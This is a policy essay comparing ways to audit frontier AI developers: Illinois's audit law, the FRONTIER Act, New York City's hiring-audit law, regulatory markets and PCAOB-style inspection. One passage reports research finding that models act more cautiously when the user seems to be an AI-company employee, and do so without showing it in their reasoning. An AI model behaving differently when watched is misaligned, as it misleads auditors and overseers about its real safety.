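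Developers could respond to an adverse finding in ways that make audits less useful. Managers might explain a lapse to the auditor only in conversation, or press the auditor to call it a minor observation rather than a material deviation. They might also rewrite the framework to promise testing "where appropriate", which would do the most harm because the next auditor would have no clear rule to check. Illinois audits have not begun, so nobody knows how common these responses will be. X's decision to replace the auditor that had criticized it under the EU's Digital Services Act suggests the worry is realistic.

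#### Legal privilege

A developer might rely on legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. It could ask its lawyers to investigate a lapse in its procedure and advise on a remedy. It could then speak freely to them and fix the procedure before the auditor arrived.

Attorney-client privilege does not cover the lapse itself. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a court could still see the logs showing that employees used the model from March 1.

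Privilege can also hinder an auditor, as FTI found at X. The access clause in the Illinois act does not mention privileged documents. A developer that gave its auditor a memo from its lawyers might lose the right to withhold that memo in court. The risk is smaller for documents prepared for litigation. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not given up protection for such documents by showing them to its auditor.

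Legislators could remove much of the uncertainty by stating in law that sharing a document with the auditor does not waive privilege. They should also make clear that a developer cannot withhold test results and access logs by sending copies to its lawyers.

#### Confidential reports to regulators

Another option is to give the full report to officials and keep it from everyone else. Illinois already exempts such reports from public records requests. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exemption for IVOs' reports, but not for the full compliance audits that developers would send to the Under Secretary. Developers would have to rely on the general exemptions in federal law for those audits.

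Confidentiality protects the developer from journalists and makes the report harder for injured people to obtain, but the Attorney General can still sue. Lower fines for developers that report and fix their own mistakes would encourage frankness more than confidentiality does. In a mild version of this idea, the EU requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories also agree that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

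Under the FRONTIER Act, victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO, the outside reviewer, unless they proved wilful misconduct. The bill gives the developer no such immunity. The IVO's immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe, so it would not clearly stop a developer from suing its IVO over a harsh report.

### When publication costs more than the fine

A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would take in the maximum Illinois fine of $1 million in about 26 minutes. If the published report led customers to cut their spending by 0.1 percent, the developer would lose $20 million in yearly revenue, 20 times the fine.

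Other authorities can read the report too. If New York's law applied, the state could seek up to $1 million for the same breach of the framework. The AI Office could ask the developer about its in-house testing, so a finding that costs little in Illinois could lead to a much more expensive case in Europe.

The DSA's early history gives some support to the idea that publicity works before fines do. Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began requesting information and publishing preliminary findings, although its early cases produced no fines in the first year. But those platforms knew that very large fines could follow, and Illinois does not back its reports with a comparable threat.

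Adverse findings also attract less publicity once they become common, as happened under the DSA after almost every platform had received a negative overall opinion. In Illinois, the developer can write the summary that most people will read, and that summary might say only that the company substantially complied.

A developer has the strongest motive to redact the findings that could embarrass it most. In Illinois, anything it redacts from the version its customers see is also missing from the Attorney General's copy.

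## Whether mandatory audits come too early

A fine for an unfavorable audit finding is fair only if the finding is reliable. Critics of mandatory audits doubt that auditors can produce reliable findings yet, partly because of the shortage of qualified people.

Financial auditors use accounting standards, which define how a company should present its accounts, and auditing standards, which govern how the auditor gathers and records evidence. The Illinois act requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI has no counterpart to accounting standards. Nobody has settled how much help a model may give with a virus, or how many dangerous requests a filter must stop.

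Audit methods are also unsettled. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), assessors of frontier models also lack technical standards for testing capabilities, which makes their results hard to compare.

In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. If models are also more cautious with auditors, even a careful test could make a filter or a refusal look more dependable than it is.

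Requiring audits before there is a standard could do some harm, because auditors may then check whatever is easiest, such as whether a document exists. Homewood and colleagues, who favour outside reviews, warn that they can become box-ticking when a company's commitments are vague. They cite a framework in which Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which a company could satisfy without ever asking an expert.

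Audits could also preserve weak methods, because a developer whose virus test has passed one audit has a reason to keep it after researchers find a better test. The public may also read too much into a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company, for instance by confirming that its public chatbot is well protected when a business partner has a version that isn't.

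### New York City's experience with Local Law 144

New York City required AI audits before anyone had settled how to do them. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also left auditors or a standards body to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

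*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what happened in the first few months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ among other employers.

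The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies, for example, if a tool's score counts for more than any other factor in a decision, so two employers using identical software could have different duties if they weigh its score differently. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

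Some employers may have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Those clients may have withheld their audits for financial reasons. The researchers put the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

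Enforcement was weak too. Mayuga (2025) told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the responsible agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, had been given no new resources for the job, and had received few complaints.

Six months later, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Seventy-five percent of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the agency, so the low number of complaints is a poor measure of how well employers complied. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

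### How far the hiring law bears on frontier developers

Missing standards explain only part of this failure, since the impact ratio is simple to calculate. The law worked badly mostly because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them, had reason to hide bad results and faced little risk of getting caught.

Coverage should be much less of a problem in Illinois. Only a few companies are large enough to need an auditor, and a developer can't avoid the requirement by describing its procedures differently. Outsiders still can't measure how much computation a company used to train a model, so they may be unsure whether a developer close to the threshold needs an audit.

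The incentive to hide bad results applies more directly to frontier AI. A developer that skips its Illinois audit risks a fine of $1 million, but it may prefer that to a report that injured people could use in court. Still, a missing report from one of a handful of well-known companies would be hard to overlook.

Enforcement is the most worrying parallel. New York City officials missed most of the apparent problems in audits that consisted largely of a few ratios. Illinois officials will have to decide, often from a redacted report, whether an auditor examined enough release files and whether a risk officer had real authority. The Illinois act at least charges developers for its administrative costs, whereas the city agency had to rely on its existing staff.

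### Auditing a company against its own promises

Supporters of early mandates can reply that a compliance audit doesn't need a shared safety standard, because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework.

The strength of this reply depends on how clearly the framework is written. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace optional wording with if-then commitments, such as a specific test score that triggers a consultation with outside experts. They also suggest that reviewers list the passages that are too vague to check. California's abandoned audit clause and New York's S. 10373 both include the second idea. Illinois does not expressly require such a list, although an auditor could include one in the recommendations.

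The paper gives examples of two ways to make a framework testable, a list of controls and a scale of maturity. In a list of controls, one objective might be to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. The controls might include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and marks each one yes or no.

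The maturity scale has five levels. If a company has promised to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, it is at the lowest level when it makes few or no forecasts. At the third level, the usual target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the results in their decisions. At the top level, its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters.

Yes-or-no controls, such as whether a required meeting took place, are easier to audit, but staff can hold every meeting and still miss an error in the safety case. Grading the whole process could reveal such an error, though it costs more and leaves more room for reviewers to disagree.

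Homewood and colleagues also combine their options into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with a model-testing firm | The same, with subject experts |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
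| Method | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package comes close to the paperwork exercise that critics fear. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that its high-level evidence gives limited assurance and can miss failures in daily work. Interviews help, but employees whose pay depends on the company's success may keep quiet. The recommendations draw on audits in other industries, and the paper does not test them at an AI company.

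### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues answer the worry about false comfort by having each auditor state how much confidence the work supports. Applied to the virus commitment, their four levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model scored 58 percent in the auditor's own test, and the company's documents match its policy | Practice that differs from the documents |
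| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The auditor repeated the company's virus test, and the risk officer approved this release in time | Problems in releases outside the sample; secret models |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | No release skipped approval, and the company ran no large undisclosed training | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company has no secret copy without a filter, even if it tried to hide one | Completely new methods of evasion |

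Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in the methods. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

They also stress that their cost estimates are very rough. But if the figures are about right, a level 2 audit would cost at least as much as Illinois's maximum fine for a first failure to have one.

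The scale measures how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the developer is. An auditor at level 4 could be almost certain that a developer follows its framework even if that framework is terrible. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against industry best practices as well as their own policies, but for many catastrophic risks those practices are still disputed.

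### What the pilots have shown

Early trials have covered only parts of such an audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at level 1. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work for its gpt-oss models, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems.

In another trial, which addressed the problem of access, the software group OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on a protected computing environment. It lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing confidential information. So far the partners have tried it only on small models that are not in commercial use.

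The fullest test of an organisational method took place outside the frontier industry. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a review in which the reviewer interviews staff and examines data, models and test results. The reviewer first works out who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, then grades the work against best practices and recommends improvements.

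The researchers tried their method on a private company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They found problems specific to each system, and interviews with six experts also supported the method. The trials also showed that reviewers need flexibility and that the timing of a review matters. But the researchers were testing their own method, on two systems that pose no catastrophic risk, and they call for larger and longer studies. The results suggest that reviewing people and processes together is practical, which is useful for Illinois auditors, but they reveal little about how well the method would work on a secretive developer.

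### Do mandates produce standards?

Delaying mandates until audit methods mature can slow the methods' development, because few companies will pay to develop an audit that nobody requires. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* treats mandatory outside audits as the baseline for responsible development and proposes that industry and civil society write the standards.

History gives the argument some support. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began certifying aircraft under a 1926 law that industry leaders had championed, and tightened its standards considerably after a major crash in 1956. Drug approval became mandatory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. These cases suggest that regulators can start with imperfect rules and improve them, and that if an industry waits for better rules, they may come only after a disaster.

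Requiring audits doesn't automatically improve them, as Local Law 144 shows. The law gave auditors paying customers, but the Comptroller was still finding basic problems two years later. In July 2025, Groves and colleagues described AI assurance in general as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

Delaying the start date does not guarantee that audit methods will be settled in time. New York City allowed about a year and a half between passing its audit law and enforcing it, roughly as long as Illinois has allowed before its 2028 start date. The city held two rounds of consultation and postponed the start twice, but its final rules still left the main questions about method to others.

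A better approach would require officials to learn from the early audits. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government set binding standards of adequacy on a fixed cycle and that private verifiers contribute their assessments to the next round of standards. Illinois officials will be able to learn from published audit reports, but heavy redaction could make those reports much less useful.

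The rules that officials and companies are writing in late 2026 are unlikely to settle what counts as adequate risk management. California's criteria for approving verification organizations and the EU AI Office's scoring system cover who may carry out assessments, and the companies themselves are writing the internal standards due under the White House accord.

Some audit firms already check companies against general standards for managing AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001. These standards can help an auditor assess whether a company has a sensible process, but not whether a filter that stops 95 percent of dangerous requests is good enough. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its minimum requirements for frameworks could begin to settle that question.

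### Where developers and policy groups stand

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum supported outside assessments "where appropriate", with developers choosing their timing and depth. It described them as a complement to internal work and stressed that the field was young. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since supported the Illinois mandate, so the main complaints that it is premature now come from trade groups.

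OpenAI has also proposed third-party audits in a blueprint for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the blueprint's duties form a sequence, though they look like a list, and that audits and other important requirements depend on steps OpenAI leaves unstated. This criticism is more useful than a general call to wait because it lets legislators ask what has to come first.

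The Center for Democracy & Technology calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge. Tests often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. But the center thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, and it has published eight factors that effective assessment requires.

### Where the objection still holds

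The case for waiting is weakest when an audit checks only compliance. Illinois's audit requirement is unlikely to lock in poor practice, because a developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the change and a justification. Vague commitments remain a problem, but auditors who report them give legislators a reason to demand clearer ones.

In an adequacy review under the FRONTIER Act, one licensed reviewer might recommend lowering the virus threshold to 45 percent while another, equally competent, accepted 60. Publishing both reviewers' reasons would help experts work towards a standard, but fining a developer for choosing one reviewer's number over the other's would be hard to defend. It therefore makes some sense for now that the bill sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, even though this weakens the review.

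Audits could still give false comfort in Illinois, where a developer may write its own summary of an audit that never examined whether its framework was good enough. The legislature could easily reduce that risk by requiring every summary to say in its first paragraph that the audit did not examine this.

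## Government supervision or private auditors

Auditors who have no agreed methods will sometimes do poor work, and the Illinois act gives nobody the routine job of catching it. A government can respond by examining developers itself or by keeping a close watch on the auditors. Applied to the promise that a filter stops 95 percent of dangerous virus requests, the main options look like this:

- Direct supervision: officials open the filter logs themselves and tell the developer what to change.
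- Private auditing: the developer hires a firm to open the logs, and no public body reviews the firm's work.
- Supervised auditing: the developer hires a firm, but a public body licenses such firms and inspects some of their audits.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes the fullest case for giving the work to private firms. Hadfield and Clark think agencies struggle to turn a goal such as "no help with biological weapons" into technical rules that keep up with new models. Companies and industry standards bodies have the skills to write such rules, but they are not accountable to voters. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose that governments set the outcomes they want, private regulators work out how to achieve them, and developers be required to buy the services of a licensed regulator.

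An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a general principle. For biological weapons, the scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The government announces when it expects to license testing firms, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one.
2. A group of experts judges applicants against a principle: the firm's tests must justify high confidence that attackers cannot use a model to get closer to certain biological toxins.
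3. Each firm proposes its own method. One might hire virologists to attack the filter by hand, while another trains a model to search for ways past it.
4. The experts keep re-evaluating the firms and make the principle more specific as they learn. A firm that falls short can lose its licence.

Firms would compete on price and method but, in theory, not on leniency, because a firm that missed the required outcome would lose its licence. Developers' fees would attract investors and engineers to the problem. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments could invent the necessary tools even if they could hire the engineers, because public bodies are poorly suited to taking that kind of risk. A firm could hold licences in several countries, so one contract might satisfy regulators in both the US and Europe.

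With government authorization, these private regulators could impose requirements on developers and collect fines, whereas the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act can only recommend changes.

The idea is older than most frontier AI laws. Clark worked at OpenAI when the pair wrote an early version of it, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. He now works at Anthropic, a company that such a market would regulate.

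When applied to catastrophic risk, the proposal is weakest at measuring outcomes. Officials can count car accidents, but they cannot wait for epidemics to find out whether a testing firm they licensed is doing its job. They can use substitute measures, such as a Chinese technical standard that requires chatbots to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions they should refuse, and at most 5 percent of those they should answer. Such a test measures how a chatbot responds to a set of questions, but does not show whether a determined attacker could get what they wanted from it.

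The licensing experts would therefore have to judge the firms' methods directly, which requires much of the knowledge that the market was supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more technical experts of their own.

### Competition for lenient reviews

Suppose three licensed firms review six developers, two each. One firm recommends lowering a client's virus threshold from 60 percent to 45. The client moves to a firm that accepts 60, and the strict firm loses half its income. The other firms notice, and after a few years all three might accept 60, even without any bribery or lying.

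AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to schemes in which developers select and pay their verifiers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge a related risk, that private regulators competing for business will help their clients cheat on the government's goals. They mainly rely on officials to monitor results and credibly threaten to restrict or revoke the regulators' licences. They add that rival regulators would have a reason to expose one that won clients by being lenient, and that limits on market share could stop any one regulator from dominating.

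These remedies work best in a large market, and frontier AI is a very small one. If officials revoked one of the three licences, two developers would need a new reviewer at once, and only two other firms could take them on. Officials might well give the offender another chance instead. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. They also argue that five or ten private regulators are easier to oversee than a thousand companies, but that advantage almost disappears when there are only six companies.

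Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to change regulators easily, because regulators that can lose clients will keep improving their methods. But this freedom also lets developers drop a critical auditor. Under the Digital Services Act, X replaced the auditor that had criticised it. A licensing body could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum contract length and asking developers to explain any early switch.

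Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally, as in the Gujarat reform, would remove their reason to please clients. It would also remove most of the benefit of a market, because a firm that cannot win clients gains little from inventing a better test. A compromise would be to give more assignments to firms whose findings are confirmed when someone else repeats the work.

AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own money behind each assessment, but insurers have little data for pricing catastrophes.

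Connecticut is trying a different incentive. According to AI Frontiers, a spring 2026 law lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years. Certification will help a company in court without shielding it completely, so companies have a reason to seek a certificate but not to choose the strictest certifier.

### What officials can do that auditors cannot

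A private auditor who cannot get a document can complain in the report or resign, while a government supervisor can have the legal power to demand it. The EU's AI Office, for example, can require access to a model's weights and fine a company that refuses.

Officials can also use secret information. If an intelligence agency knows that a group is trying to obtain a particular virus, a government reviewer can test the model on that virus first. Judging whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerously accurate can require classified facts. Private reviewers could receive security clearances, but the government would still decide who got them and what those reviewers saw.

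Finally, a public supervisor does not need the developer to rehire it. Even if developers pay a levy towards its costs, they can't switch to a cheaper or more lenient one.

The existing public bodies have only some of these advantages. At the start of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. The British government founded it in 2023 because it believed governments should provide publicly accountable evaluations of AI. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works on standards and model tests. But Hadfield and Clark note that neither country requires developers to meet these bodies' standards or use their tests.

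The British institute has many experts but no general power to inspect a developer. The AI Office has strong powers, but its evaluation unit is small. Both national institutes mostly test models, so checking whether a risk officer can really stop a release would be new work for them.

Congress has not settled the American center's future role: the FRONTIER Act drops the June draft's plan to have it license IVOs.

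One obstacle to direct supervision is pay, because governments and AI companies compete for the same experts, as the chairs of the EU Code warned. Another is political change. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the Commerce Department the results of their adversarial tests, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, though a president could still appoint officials who rarely used the powers it gave them.

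Companies can also influence public supervisors without paying them a fee. Hadfield and Clark list lobbying, campaign donations, shared professional networks and the supervisor's dependence on industry for information.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a supervisor delegates more than it can oversee. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid the people who did this work on its 737 MAX.

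Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had concealed an important change to this software from the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements. The group's report omitted the software, as did US airlines' manuals and training materials. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A House committee later found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information.

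Hadfield and Clark describe the FAA's oversight as grossly underfunded and note that government inspectors had repeatedly reported its weaknesses before the crashes. Officials already knew about the problem and did not fix it, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

A frontier auditor would at least not be the developer's employee, but separate firms can also fail if no one checks their work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies assessed how safe other companies' debt was. They were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Hadfield and Clark count them as another failure of delegated regulation.

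The closest parallel in AI policy is the White House accord's internal team, which checks controls that its employer designed. The accord also includes an external auditor and a board committee, but no public body to inspect either.

### How the US inspects financial auditors

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. The board registers audit firms, sets standards for them, inspects their work and punishes violations. Most of its money comes from a yearly fee on public companies and brokers, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, so its funding does not depend on the audit firms' goodwill.

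An inspection has several stages:

1. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and other firms at least once every three years.
2. They choose some of the firm's audits, mostly the riskier ones and a few at random, and examine parts of each file.
3. They record a serious deficiency if the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.
4. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to contest it. The board may change the findings. The firm can also ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, to review them.
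5. The board publishes the report. Criticism of the firm's own quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

An inspector can find a deficiency in an audit even when the company's accounts were correct. In the AI example, an auditor might open five release files and report that the risk officer approved all 40 releases. Even if the officer had approved all 40, an inspector could record a deficiency because the auditor did not have enough evidence to know.

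In 2025 inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. The results below come from Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*:

| Audit firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
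| US firms outside the global networks, with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

These rates probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones, but they differ widely between firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports rates of 5 percent for Deloitte and EY, 9 percent for PwC and 13 percent for KPMG, but 33 percent for Grant Thornton and 34 percent for BDO, down from 86 percent for BDO in 2023. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they selected.

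A client or investor could not have learned this from the audit opinions, which look much the same whether or not the auditor did the work. Illinois reports will describe the auditor's methods, so readers should learn a little more from them, but nobody will routinely compare those descriptions with the auditor's files.

### Pressure on the accounting board since 2025

The deficiency rates fell while the board itself was in trouble. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, and the Senate removed the provision. Several other changes followed:

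- Chair Erica Williams left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, as Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, reports.
- Enforcement slowed. The board completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. More than 98 percent of the year's fines in such cases came under Williams.
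- The board cut its 2026 budget by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million and planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817. It also cut the chair's salary by 52 percent.
- In January 2026 the SEC named four new members, including a retired EY partner, Demetrios Logothetis, as chair (CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026)).
- In August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.
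- In November it approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, and a plan to overhaul inspections (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, and says inspectors might then inspect more audits (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). This could help inspectors find weak audits sooner. It would also give the firms some influence over which audits inspectors choose.

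George Kramer, a former lawyer at the board, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the figures suggest. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Kramer puts the chance that luck in the choice of audits explains the fall from 20 to 8 percent at about 1 in 14,000. The audits, the inspections or the regulator's attitude must therefore have changed. The reports on the four firms were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but calls this speculation.

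EY instead attributes its fall from 28 to 5 percent to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The wider figures do not show which explanation is right. Favouritism towards the Big Four would not explain why medium-sized US firms improved even more. A general softening of inspections would probably have lowered the rate for foreign network firms, but that rate rose slightly. In October Logothetis said the board was still working out what had caused the improvement.

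Outsiders cannot find out whether findings were removed from inspection reports, because the law keeps the drafts confidential. A law creating a similar body for AI auditors could avoid this doubt by requiring that body to publish how many findings it removed or softened, and why. Technical details, such as those of a virus filter, could stay secret.

### Where each law fits

| Law or bill | Closest model | Who checks the outside reviewers |
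|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Direct supervision, with private model testers | The AI Office, through Model Reports |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Direct supervision, mostly on the basis of developers' own documents | No outside review required |
| Illinois act | Private auditing | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General could challenge an audit in court |
| White House accord | Private auditing | The developer's board committee |
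| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Between private and supervised auditing | The state, through binding rules and fines |
| Digital Services Act | Private auditing alongside direct supervision | Nobody routinely; the Commission investigates platforms itself |
| S. 10373, New York (pending) | Private auditing, then supervised auditing from 2029 | A state office that accredits verifiers |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (pending) | Supervised auditing, with strong public powers | The state, which licenses examiners |
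| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Supervised auditing, but optional | A state agency, through designation, registration and complaints |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Private compliance audits; supervised adequacy reviews | The Under Secretary, for licensed IVOs only |

The supervised schemes rely mainly on deciding who may enter the market and whom to expel. The accounting board stands out because it regularly inspects finished work. Without such inspections, a licence does little more than Gujarat's certificates did, because officials learn of a careless review only if somebody complains.

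Regular inspection would be easier to arrange for frontier AI than for accounting. The PCAOB has to pick from thousands of audits, whereas a public body could re-examine every frontier audit in the country each year. But a deficiency rate based on six audits would mean very little, so the inspectors would have to publish their reasons in each case.

### Evidence that would favour one model

Illinois could learn a lot from its first audits in 2028 by paying a second team to repeat part of each one. If the two teams nearly always agreed, private auditing might be good enough for checking compliance. If the original auditors' mistakes favoured the developer about as often as they went against it, better training and standards would be the obvious remedy. If most mistakes favoured the developer, the state should change who chooses and pays the auditor.

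OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to face both auditors required by Illinois and questions from the European AI Office, which will allow a comparison of private auditing with government supervision. The case for direct supervision will be stronger if the Office finds serious lapses in files that an auditor had already read, and weaker if it takes two years to request a file that the auditor opened within a week.

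The case for supervised auditing also needs evidence that the supervisor will act. It would be useful evidence if a licensing body suspended a reviewer with important clients and kept the suspension in place after those clients complained. In accounting, corrections to company accounts over the next few years should help show whether the low 2025 deficiency rates were real. If companies start withdrawing accounts that the Big Four had approved, Kramer's suspicion will look much more plausible.

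Whether government or private auditors are the better choice may depend on the task. Checking the date of a risk officer's signature requires no secrets and little scientific knowledge, so a private firm under regular inspection could do it well. Deciding whether a model gives dangerous help with a weapon can depend on classified facts, and only a government can order a developer to stop.
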